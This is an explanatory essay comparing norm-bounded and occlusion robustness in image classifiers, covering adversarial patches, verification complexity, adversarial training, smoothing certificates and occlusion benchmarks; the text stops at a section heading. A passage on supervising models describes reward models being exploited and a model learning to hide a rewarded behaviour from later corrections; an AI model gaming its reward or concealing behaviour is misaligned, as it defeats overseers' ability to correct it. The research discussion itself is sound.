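# Occlusion robustness and norm-bounded robustness as safety goals

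## What do robustness to small changes and robustness to hidden regions each require?

An image recognition system is robust if its answer stays the same when the picture changes. Much of the research concerns two kinds of change, which can be illustrated with two altered copies of a photograph of a 70 km/h speed limit sign. One copy has faint noise over the whole image, too weak for a driver to notice. The other is unchanged except for a sticker over the 7. The noisy copy still plainly reads 70, but the other shows only a red ring, a zero and a sticker, and it is not obvious that anyone should read it as 70.

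A classifier is a program that assigns each picture a label from a fixed list of categories. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the term adversarial example for a picture that is close to an ordinary one but gets a wrong label. They made Inception v3, a standard network of the time, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change people cannot see. A picture with a sticker added is not close to the original in that sense, so anyone who wants to promise robustness must first specify the threat model, meaning the changes an attacker may make.

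### Two sets of allowed changes

In their paper on *OccRob*, a tool for checking networks against covered regions, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) define robustness in a way that fits both copies of the sign. A classifier is robust at a picture x, for a given set of altered versions of x, if it gives every picture in the set the same label that it gives x. A classifier that mislabels x and gives every altered version the same wrong label also passes, so careful studies count only pictures that the model gets right to begin with. What the definition requires depends on which altered versions are in the set.

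For norm-bounded robustness, the set holds all pictures x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The expression on the left measures the total size of the change: raise the absolute change in each colour value to the power p, add up the results, and take the p-th root. The limit ε is fixed in advance. Three choices of p dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner explain them in plain terms. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on L∞ lets every pixel move a little. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change slightly. L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all, however much they differ. (Strictly, L0 is not a norm, but the field treats it as one.)

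The patch set lets the attacker pick one region P of limited size, anywhere in the picture, and give the pixels inside it any values. All other pixels stay unchanged. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the altered picture as r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z, where r is a grid of ones with zeros inside P, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and z is any picture. They also assume that the attacker knows the model and the defence completely, as an attacker who prints and attaches a real patch might. The defender needs a cautious estimate of the patch's size. Defences against norm-bounded changes need similar information, since their designers have to know the norm and ε.

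### How the sizes compare

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and, at three colour values per pixel, 150,528 numbers. With each number scaled from 0 to 1, a common noise limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A square patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. This is 2% of the image, the standard test size in this line of work. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also uses a 2% square.

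| Measure | Noise of 8/255 on every value | One 32 by 32 patch, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 50,176 | 1,024 |
| Largest change to one value (L∞) | 0.03 | 1 |
| Straight-line size (L2) | 12.2 | 55.4 |

The L2 figures are 8/255 × √150,528 for the small change and √3,072 for the patch. The patch reaches 55.4 only if every value under it flips from one end of the scale to the other. Over mid-grey pixels, it can reach at most about half that.

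Neither set of allowed changes contains the other. The noise can change pixels all over the picture, which no single patch can do, but the patch can move one value about 32 times as far as the noise limit allows. The two sets share only changes that are within the noise limit and stay inside one small square.

Raising ε until the norm-bounded set includes every patch does not merge the two goals into one, because the set then also includes many other changes. Under L∞, ε would have to be 1, which allows every possible picture, so a robust classifier would have to give every picture the same label. Under L2, the limit would have to be 55.4, which is enough to change all 150,528 values by 0.14 each. That could turn a photograph whose values have a standard deviation below 0.14, such as one of a sign on a foggy road, into a blank grey rectangle, and the classifier would still have to find the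 sign. L0 works better, since a limit of 1,024 pixels includes every patch of that size, but it also includes every scatter of 1,024 separate pixels. There are vastly more of these than there are positions for a 32 by 32 square, which fits into the image in only 193 × 193 = 37,249 places, few enough for a defender to check each one.

### Three things that the word "occlusion" covers

In the simplest case, the occlusion is accidental, as when mud, a branch or a parked van hides part of the sign. In the second case, one uniform colour fills the region, like a piece of black tape. Testers like this case because it is easy to produce and describe. In the third case, an attacker has optimised the region's content to push the model toward a wrong label, which makes it an adversarial patch in the strict sense.

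A guarantee against all hostile content in P also covers black tape or mud that fits inside P, because a patch attacker could have chosen either one. The reverse does not follow, because a model that copes with every grey square may still fail against a printed pattern. The guarantee also holds only up to its size limit, so one for 2% of the pixels does not cover a van that hides half the sign.

Some papers use "occlusion" more loosely still. Guo and colleagues distinguish uniform covering from multiform covering, in which each pixel in the rectangle may move by up to ε from its original value. With a small ε, multiform covering hides nothing and only adds faint noise within a rectangle, which is exactly the overlap between the two sets above. Even so, they show two 70 km/h signs that a network reads as 30, one after a 5 by 5 multiform change and the other after a 3 by 3 uniform one. When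 they checked a small traffic-sign network on 21 images, allowing a 5 by 5 change at any position, they found a label-changing alteration for 9 of the images at ε = 0.05 and for 19 at ε = 0.40. The network was weak by current standards (79% accuracy), so we can infer little about good models from these counts, but they do show that "robust to occlusion" can mean quite different things depending on how far the covered pixels may move.

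### Why one colour is easier to check than many

How freely the cover can vary also affects how hard it is to check whether a network is robust. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, establish this for networks whose internal units output only +1 or −1, a design that suits small devices.

The non-uniform occlusion problem is to decide, for a given network, picture and window size, whether some position of the window and some filling, with each pixel set to any value from 0 to 255, changes the label. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The proof represents each variable of an arbitrary logical formula as a pixel, true if the pixel is brighter than 127.5 and false otherwise. It then constructs a network that outputs +1 exactly when the pixels satisfy the formula, and starts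 from a picture that the network labels −1. Any filling that changes the label is a solution to the formula, so a fast method for checking occlusions would also solve logical formulas quickly. However, the proof lets the window cover the entire picture, so it does not show that a 2% patch is hard to check.

With a uniform cover, the same question can be answered quickly. Each unit in the network's first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels. If all the covered pixels share one colour c, that sum has the form m·c + q, a straight line that crosses zero at most once, so the unit switches between −1 and +1 at no more than one value of c. Later layers depend only on the first layer's outputs, so the final label cannot change between neighbouring switching points. A layer of N units has at most N switching points, and Goyal and Dutta's procedure tries N + 1 colours at each position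 of the window. In their worked example, a six-pixel picture with four pixels covered, the two first-layer sums are 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, which cross zero at c = −1 and c = −1.5. Brightness is never negative, so testing one colour is enough to check every uniform cover that could occur there.

The procedure as printed has a small gap, though the theorem still holds. It uses each switching point to represent the interval above it, but a unit whose sum falls as c rises still outputs +1 at the switching point and changes only just after. A safe version also tests one colour strictly inside each interval, which roughly doubles the work.

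The same picture explains why varied colours are much harder to handle. With one free colour value, the N switching points cut a line into at most N + 1 pieces. With k free values, the switching points become flat surfaces that cut a k-dimensional space, and the number of pieces can grow like N to the power k. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard bound for networks in general. Three free values, enough for one uniform colour in a colour photograph, are still manageable, but a 32 by 32 colour patch has 3,072 if every pixel can vary separately.

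The easy case also depends on the +1/−1 units. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Froese and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks of unlimited depth it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, even when the input is a single number. Their construction extracts the digits of that number layer by layer, so one number can encode a long list of choices, whereas in a binarized network all the switching points come from the first layer. A uniform cover of free colour is a single number of this kind. This theorem is better evidence of hardness than the earlier claim by Guo and colleagues that checking uniform covers is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their hardness argument showed only that the task is a special case of a hard problem, and such special cases are often easy.

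These are worst-case results, and real networks can be easier to check. On networks of 70 to 1,300 units, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, at most about 7% of OccRob's queries on uniform covers ran out of time. Other questions are harder in principle. One is whether any trigger exists, meaning a single alteration that fools the network on many inputs at once. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that, for triggers built from a fixed set of values, this problem is a full complexity level above ordinary robustness checking.

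### What the right answer is

The right answer for the noisy copy of the sign is 70. Refusal, meaning declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient, would be a fault, since all the evidence is there. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue this explicitly in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* and give an example of a scoring rule that ignores it. One published defence for handwritten digits scored 75.5% on a measure that does not penalise refusing an altered image. The test allowed changes of up to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, but for 99.3% of the test images, some change as small as 0.02 could make the defence refuse.

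A sticker can remove the information needed to classify a sign. Suppose two photographs match everywhere except inside region P, where one shows a 7 and the other a 3. Covering P with the same grey sticker makes them identical, so a classifier that always answers must give them the same label and be wrong about at least one. Better training cannot fix this. Noise of 8/255 cannot make the two photographs identical, because they would have to differ by no more than 16/255 at every value, and a black stroke on a white background differs from bare white by nearly the whole scale.

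When part of a sign is covered, a model should keep its label only while enough evidence for it remains, and otherwise output "cannot tell". Whether enough remains depends much more on what the cover hides than on its size. Suppose speed limits come in tens, and a sticker is placed on a 70 sign. If it hides the first digit, the limit could be 30, 50 or 70, and the model should decline to choose. If it hides the second digit, the limit can only be 70, and the model should give that answer. If it is on the grey pole below, it has no bearing on the label. Chen and colleagues let the penalty for refusing fall as the size of the change grows, which seems sensible for noise. It works badly for covers, because stickers of about the same size can call for different behaviour.

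Answering "cannot tell" also has limits when the attacker chooses what the cover shows. If the attacker covers the 7 on a 70 sign with a well-printed 3, the result is a picture of a 30 sign, and a model that refused to classify it would have to refuse genuine 30 signs too. Refusal can help when the cover looks like a cover or its content clashes with the rest of the scene, but no method that sees only the one image can detect a perfect forgery.

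### Right, wrong, refused

When a model can refuse to answer, each picture has three possible outcomes: a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. Researchers have disagreed about how to score refusals. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and a single confident mistake on any attacker's picture breaks the defence. The model is not penalised for abstaining on an attack, but it must still get 80% of a set of clean pictures right. *Playing it Safe* (2019) likewise penalises refusal only on natural pictures. Neither scheme penalises a lucky guess at a hidden digit. The contest excludes such cases because its human judges discard every picture they find ambiguous, and those are the pictures on which refusal is the right answer.

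*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) treats a model that may refuse to answer as a classifier f paired with a selection function g, which equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it returns "don't know". Coverage is the average of g, or the share of inputs the model answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model is given 1,000 signs, refuses 200 and misreads 16 of the other 800, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. A second model that answers all 1,000 and misreads 90 has full coverage and a selective risk of 9%. The second model reads 910 signs correctly and the first reads 784, so which is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

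Both numbers are averages over whatever pictures the tester collected, so they don't show which pictures the model refused. The cautious model might have refused exactly the 200 signs with a digit covered, or it might have refused 200 clean signs in poor light and guessed at every covered one. Coverage would be 80% either way, so a tester has to measure clean, covered and attacked pictures separately to find out which happened.

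## What does robustness to small changes secure, and does it carry over to patches?

Most robustness research has studied the noisy copy of the speed limit sign rather than the sticker. One reason is that the correct label for the noisy copy is undisputed, so testers can reuse the original label without having anyone check the altered picture. The set of allowed changes can also be defined in one line of mathematics, so different laboratories can test against exactly the same set.

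Small changes are also easy to search. A network learns by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. An attacker can use the same procedure to adjust the picture's pixels instead of the weights, moving them in the direction that increases the error. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini points out how unusual this is in computer security. Nobody can use gradients to find the bugs in a compiled program, but anyone who can train an image classifier can also attack it. Carlini expects to know within two days whether a new defence for an image classifier works.

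### Training on the worst small change

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked pictures. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y its label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right label. The attacker solves the maximum by finding the change δ, within the limit ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer solves the minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst loss as small as possible on average (E) over the training pictures.

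Nobody can solve the attacker's part exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L∞ limit, each step moves every colour value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, then brings any value more than ε from its original back within that limit. Wu and colleagues ran 7 or 50 steps for each attacked picture, which makes training several times slower. The method gives no certificate, because PGD may not find the worst change.

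Training a network on small changes does protect it against those changes. On photographs of ten people's faces, PGD noise of 8/255 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 98.9% to zero. A network trained with a noise limit that rose in stages to 16/255 kept 73.6% accuracy, though its accuracy on clean photographs fell to 90.6%.

### Proving a radius by adding noise

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs an ordinary classifier f on the copies, and returns the most common answer. The classifier is usually trained on noisy pictures too, because otherwise it would do badly on the copies.

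The proof needs only the size of the majority. Suppose f answers "70" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, and an attacker then shifts the picture by δ. The share can fall, but the two clouds of noisy copies overlap, and this limits how far. The worst possible f answers "70" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ and something else on the other side. For that f, the share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The share stays above one half as long as

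‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

No attack with an L2 size smaller than the radius can change the answer, regardless of how f works internally. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

This radius is tiny next to a patch. The defender can only estimate p from a sample, and if the classifier gives the same answer on all 1,000 noisy copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p exceeds 0.993. The radius is then at most 2.46σ. With σ = 1, the heaviest noise that Wu and colleagues used, this covers two pixels turned from black to white, a change with an L2 size of √6, or about 2.45. A hundred times as many copies would raise the number to four pixels, while a 32 by 32 patch has 1,024. Smoothing can protect against patches if the defender hides regions of the picture instead of adding noise to all of it, but that provides a different certificate.

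### Current scores

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten categories, the best defended model gets 75.3% right under noise of up to 8/255. On clean pictures it gets 93.6% right, while ordinary models reach 99.5%. After a decade of work, the best defended model fails on about a quarter of the pictures when an attacker makes a change that people would hardly notice. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024.

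ImageNet, which has full-sized photographs in 1,000 categories, is harder, and the usual limit there is only 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a large network, Swin-L, at 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.7% on clean pictures, both measured on a sample of 1,000 images.

Most papers understate how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because they rarely report what an undefended network would have scored. Bunzel found that adversarially trained models trail ordinary models of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison is rougher because more than half of the matches use a related design, as nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

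Certified scores are lower for a given size of change. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a review of the field by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives DensePure as its example of the state of the art. DensePure certified 77.8% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 54.6% at 1.5. (The essay prints these radii as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255. This looks like a mistake, since a radius of 1.5/255 would let a single colour value change by only one brightness step.) Even a radius of 1.5 is too small for one pixel to change from black to white.

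### Does the model see what people see?

One argument for treating this narrow problem as a safety goal starts from the fact that people can recognise a tortoise but cannot write down how they do it. Training passes the skill to a machine through labelled examples, and the machine then agrees with people on nearly all ordinary test pictures. But almost every picture has another close to it on which the machine and people disagree completely. Random noise almost never produces these pictures, so ordinary tests miss them, but a deliberate search finds them in seconds. If a safe system has to learn what people meant, and not just something that matches it on the test set, small changes are a clean way to check, because nobody disputes the right answer. Carlini adds that an attacker gives a good estimate of the true worst case, because if someone trying to cause a failure cannot do it, chance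 will not do it either.

The argument implies that a model that passes should categorise things more or less as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this on pairs drawn from four ImageNet classifiers with high norm-bounded robustness scores. For each pair, a search program adjusted the input of an image generator until the two classifiers confidently gave the picture different labels, such as "lion" and "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

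Each classifier matched people's choices at about chance, 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, on the pictures built to make it disagree with another classifier. This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because exactly one of the two matches whichever label a person picks, so the four scores have to average about 50%. The agreement among people is more informative. The majority vote of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time on pictures where two robust models confidently disagreed, so at least one of the models was confidently wrong about something that people could read.

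A fairer comparison uses 17 other norm-robust models that had no part in making the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are still hard for this family of models, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. Reznik and colleagues also mention a 2020 experiment on small, simple images, in which people tended to side with adversarially trained models over ordinary ones. Training on small changes seems to bring a model only part of the way to human judgement.

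### When one model supervises another

FAR.AI makes a different case, about how developers keep advanced AI systems under control. Many proposals use a helper model to train or check the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate some of the main model's outputs, a helper called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the main model is trained to score well with the helper. If the helper gives high scores to some outputs that people would reject, this training pushes the main model toward producing them.

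FAR.AI roughly rates the risk as high where the helper supplies the training signal and lower where the main model imitates human examples. The essay gives a 20% chance that someone solves the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. One of its main examples is a program that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

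That example also shows that the argument isn't limited to norm-bounded changes, because the attacking program played ordinary legal moves that no norm limited. FAR.AI needs a helper without exploitable mistakes of any kind. Researchers have studied noise on photographs most, but a helper that withstood it could still fail in many other ways.

Some people doubt that the reward model needs to be so robust. If people keep rating new outputs during training, an output that exploits the reward model soon reaches a human rater, who marks it down, and the reward model learns from the correction. It then needs to be accurate only on the kind of output the main model currently produces. On this view, poor robustness mainly reduces sample efficiency, so people must supply more ratings for the same result, and larger models have so far tended to need fewer.

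This reply helps more if one correction fixes a whole family of mistakes, because raters then need to provide only a modest number of extra ratings. If each mistake needs its own correction, that number could grow exponentially. Adversarial training of image classifiers similarly finds and corrects mistakes, and plenty remain. Another worry is that a behaviour which once earned a reward by accident will survive, and that later corrections will only teach the model to hide it. The reply seems sound where raters can easily see that an output is bad, but it is weaker where the output also fools them.

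FAR.AI is more hopeful about training methods that can tolerate a flawed helper than about making helpers robust, and Carlini's talk gives reasons for that preference. After some nine thousand papers on a problem that a five-year-old can solve, the field had gained an exact objective, a reliable way to test defences, and about fifty pages of advice on testing them, but much less actual robustness. Carlini describes a defence from a leading security conference whose measured accuracy rose under its designers' own attack, when an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code so that the attack moved the pixels the opposite way, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. In 2020, the best credible scores on CIFAR-10 seemed on track to reach about 90%, but progress then slowed badly.

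Carlini suspects that robustness to small changes was too hard a problem as posed, with an attacker who knows everything and may alter every pixel. He advises AI safety researchers to avoid any goal that includes this problem as a special case. A guarantee against patches does not include it, because the small changes cover the whole picture and a patch covers only part of it, so progress on patches does not depend on solving robustness to small changes first.

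### What distance in a norm leaves out

A norm is a stand-in for what matters, which is whether two pictures look the same to people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small distance under the norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

Two images can look alike to people without being close under a norm, because a slight rotation or shift, which people barely notice, changes nearly every pixel. In 32 by 32 pictures of a dog and a horse, a small movement changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values, one of them by at least 0.87 on the 0-to-1 scale. The L2 distance was at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4. No limit in common use allows changes that large, and networks mislabelled both altered pictures.

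To show that a small distance is not sufficient either, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. Separate groups labelled original pictures, pictures altered to fool only a network, and pictures altered by a similar amount to fool people too. In the L0 study, which used handwritten digits, changing about 4% of the pixels to mislead people reduced the share of correct answers to 3%. On a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 31 pixels, enough to add or erase a stroke. Sharif and colleagues stress that published attacks may still be invisible, since attackers who want to fool a network have no reason to pick changes that also fool people.

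This finding creates a problem for the goal itself. Suppose a picture shows a 7, and another picture within the limit shows what people read as a 1. A classifier that is robust at the first picture must call the second one a 7, and a certificate would prove that it gets the second picture wrong. Adversarial training would teach this mistake, since it gives the altered picture the original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues published a critique of norm-bounded robustness along these lines in 2020. A model can be too stable as well as too sensitive, and a score that counts only changed answers will reward a model for keeping its answer even when the correct answer has changed.

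How often this happens depends on the norm and the limit. It is easy to arrange with L0, which lets a few pixels change completely. It is also the usual result of putting a sticker over a digit, because the sticker completely changes the pixels it covers. It is rarer with faint noise, but it does happen. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites a scaling study of CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked pictures also fooled people. If so, 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 is not a sensible target for these small pictures.

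The other complaint is that someone trying to get past a camera has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. FAR.AI, drawing on 2018 work by Gilmer and colleagues, lists alternatives: rotated pictures, patches, single-pixel changes and natural photographs chosen because the model gets them wrong. Carlini admits that his own example, a tabby cat that a network classified as guacamole, is not a real threat, and treats it as a symptom of something deeper. An attacker in the physical world mostly has to avoid looking suspicious. Wu and colleagues observe that this limits the size of a sticker but not necessarily its shape or position.

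### From noise to patches and back

Wu and colleagues ran one of the clearest experiments on whether robustness to noise also protects against stickers. They used two small tasks: recognising ten people in 224 by 224 pixel photographs, and distinguishing 16 kinds of American traffic sign in 32 by 32 pixel pictures. They defended networks with adversarial training and with randomized smoothing at several strengths, then simulated three physical attacks: patterned eyeglass frames, stickers on a stop sign, and a patch that an attacker can place on any object.

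The eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of the picture. Under strong versions of the attack, accuracy fell below 40% for the best adversarially trained network, which was already below 70% on clean faces, and below 20% for smoothed networks. On stop signs, under the strongest attack, an ordinary network was 25% accurate, compared with 42.5% for adversarial training and 62.5% for smoothing. The test had only 40 stop signs, so each one counts for 2.5 points, but the defences clearly helped somewhat without solving the problem.

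Wu and colleagues then kept the min-max training method but allowed a different set of image changes. For each training picture, their program slid a grey rectangle over the image to find where it raised the loss most, then used PGD to fill the rectangle with the most harmful pattern it could find. The rectangle covered about 10% of a face picture or 5% of a sign. Networks trained this way still classified up to 90.5% of the attacked stop signs correctly, although the attack used a set of small stickers in fixed places and the training had used one movable rectangle.

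They also tested the reverse case, rectangle-trained networks against ordinary noise. The table gives accuracy under attack for one version of each defence.

| Training | Faces, patch over 10% | Signs, patch over 10% | Faces, noise of 4/255 | Signs, noise of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 58.6% | 1.7% | 61.6% |
| On noise, up to 16/255 | 34.4% | 70.2% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| On rectangles | 97.8% | 89.3% | 1.1% | 79.5% |

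On faces, neither kind of training helped against the other kind of attack. Against smaller patches, the noise-trained network did much worse than the ordinary one. With a patch covering 5% of the face picture, the ordinary network got 80.7% right and the noise-trained one 48.3%. On signs, each kind of training helped somewhat against the other attack. Wu and colleagues conclude that rectangle training is largely unhelpful against noise, which fits the face results better than the sign results. It is unclear why the two tasks differ. The sign pictures are much smaller and the sign network has only four layers, but nobody varied picture size and network depth separately.

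The patch figures probably overstate the robustness of every network in the table. Wu and colleagues computed each patch from a few sample pictures (27 for the faces) and placed it at random. An attacker who designed a patch for one picture and chose the best spot would do more damage. Rectangle training also protects less well against large patches. When the patch covered 25% of a face picture, the accuracy of the rectangle-trained network in the table fell to 24.2%.

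Robustness to noise need not carry over to patches, as a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a classifier's score for a label is a weighted sum of the colour values, with weights wᵢ. Noise with limit ε can shift the score by at most ε times the total weight, which is the sum of |wᵢ| over the whole picture. A patch can shift it by up to the sum of |wᵢ| over the covered part. If the weights are spread evenly, a patch over 2% of the picture can shift the score by 0.020 of the total weight, while noise with a limit of 8/255 can shift it by 0.031, so a score that withstands the noise also withstands the patch. If all the weight is in one 32 by 32 square, a patch over that square can shift the score 32 times as far as the noise can. Training on noise keeps the total weight down, but a network can still rely on one small region.

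The calculation makes robustness to patches look easier to carry over to small changes than it was on the faces, because real networks are not weighted sums. A network can limit the influence of any single region, so that a patch has little effect whatever it shows, but noise can still push every region slightly the wrong way at once.

Broader comparisons also suggest that robustness is specific to the attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models. Each model did worse than random guessing when scored by its worst result across the attacks.

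### Masks on 36 models

The networks in Wu's experiment are small and old. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 more recent ones, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six types of alteration: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, common corruptions such as blur and fog, and artistic renditions. The study shows whether models that cope with one type of change also tend to cope with others. It does not repeat Wu's test, because it included no norm-bounded attacks and none of the models had trained on norm-bounded noise.

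The masks are semi-transparent patterns of circles or polygons laid over the picture. The object stays visible underneath, so the masks are more like a heavy tint than a sticker. They were still the most damaging alteration for all 36 models. For ResNet50, a widely used older network, the two mask families turned 80% and 82% of correct answers into wrong ones on average, compared with 7% for the random colour shifts.

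The ranking of the models also changed with the type of alteration. ResNet50 lost fewer of its correct answers than the newer ViT-B/16 design under colour shifts (7.4% against 11.6%), but far more under the first mask family (80.4% against 45.7%). DINOv2-G, the most robust model overall, lost only 13.4% and 8.1% under the two mask families. Averaged over all six types of alteration, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the share of correct answers lost, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of 3.2 points. Larger models are usually trained on more data too, and when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two factors, almost all of the benefit was associated with size. These averages include alterations other than masks, so they are not a reliable guide to performance on covered objects.

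Zimmerli and colleagues made ResNet50 more robust to masks by retraining it on images, half of which had a faint mask. The retrained networks also handled denser masks, rotated masks and polygons with a different number of sides. On two masks where the original network lost 39% and 47% of its correct answers, the retrained networks lost less than 16%. They did noticeably worse on masks with colours absent from the training images, and training on more colours reduced this problem but did not remove it.

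Six people sorted masked pictures into ten categories to test whether the masks left enough visible to identify them. With the hardest mask at about half opacity, they got 93% right. The original ResNet50 got 26%, the retrained one 87%, and DINOv2-B, a smaller relative of the most robust model, also 87%. The study was small, with six people and 25 pictures per difficulty level, so the gap between 93% and 87% is uncertain. The original ResNet50 clearly did worse than people, and missing evidence doesn't explain its low score, since people could still recognize the pictures.

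## How well do image models recognise objects that are partly covered?

The masks that Zimmerli and colleagues used tinted the object without hiding it. Mud, leaves and parked vans are opaque, so a model has to recognise an object from the parts they leave visible. Researchers have tested how well models do this with many kinds of cover, mostly plain shapes or ordinary textures that no attacker designed.

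### Accuracy as the cover grows

Researchers usually hide 5% of each picture and record the model's accuracy, then hide 10%, and so on up to 90% or 100%. This gives a curve that starts at the model's accuracy on uncovered pictures and falls towards chance. To compare models, they often use the area under this curve, which is the average accuracy over all levels of cover.

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, divide that area by the clean accuracy A₀. With accuracies A₀, A₁, … A₂₀ measured at steps of 5%, their normalised score (NAUC) is

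NAUC = (1/A₀) × the average of (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁)/2 over the 20 steps.

A model that gets 80% right on clean pictures and averages 60% over all levels of cover scores 60/80, or 75%. The division is meant to separate robustness from general skill, but it can make a better model look worse. CLIP models are trained to match pictures with captions, and can classify a picture "zero-shot", without labelled examples, by checking which class name fits best. Van Woerden and colleagues tested one CLIP model on 18 classes of military vehicle, then trained it further on 16 pictures per class. The table shows its results under simulated snow. The last column is the plain average accuracy, which is the product of the two columns before it.

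| Further training | Clean accuracy | NAUC, snow | Average accuracy, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The fully trained version was at least as accurate as the zero-shot version at every level of snow, so anyone who needed to identify vehicles would choose it, even though the zero-shot version is the most robust by NAUC. Training only the final layer did reduce accuracy at 30% cover, where that version got 43.1% right, compared with 49.1% for the zero-shot version.

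NAUC also gives weak models more credit for guessing than it gives strong ones. A model that guesses among 18 classes is right 5.6% of the time, even when the picture is entirely grey. That is 16% of a weak model's clean accuracy of 34.8%, but only 6% of a strong model's 93.3%.

### Scattered cover and solid cover

Van Woerden and colleagues covered pictures with five grey patterns: a solid block that advances from the left edge, six vertical bars, random cells of a grid, streaks of rain, and flecks of snow one to three pixels across. With the same amount of cover for each pattern, a CLIP model with 320 million parameters had an NAUC between 76.7% and 81.1% for the block, bars and grid cells, but only 62.2% for rain and 60.4% for snow. Its accuracy on uncovered pictures was 81.0%. When about 80% of the picture was covered, accuracy fell by 21.6 points with bars and 60.2 points with rain.

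The block has a milder effect partly because the test measures cover as a percentage of the whole picture, and a block that advances from the edge hides background before it reaches the vehicle. This can't explain the result for the bars, which are evenly spaced and cross the vehicle as well. The gaps between the bars leave whole strips intact, each with perhaps a wheel or part of a turret, whereas snow breaks up every outline and small detail. The test set had only about 30 pictures per class, and each test ran once, but the difference between scattered and solid cover appeared in every model.

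In *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, Lu (2023, MIT) varied the amount of cover and, separately, its grain, from large chunks down to fine pepper noise. Accuracy was lowest at medium grain and higher at both extremes. People showed much the same pattern, which suggests that medium-grained cover destroys information any viewer would need. The two studies do not fully agree about very fine cover, since snow flecks of one to three pixels hurt recognition as much as rain did in the other study. The studies used different patterns and models, so it is hard to say where "medium" begins.

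Lu also tried inpainting, in which a second program fills the hidden pixels with plausible guesses before classification. This helped considerably with medium and fine grain, where hidden pixels have visible neighbours, but with large chunks it misled both models and people. If a large chunk hides the first digit of a speed limit, leaving the gap visible is better than filling it with a convincing guess.

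### Why transformers cope with missing pieces

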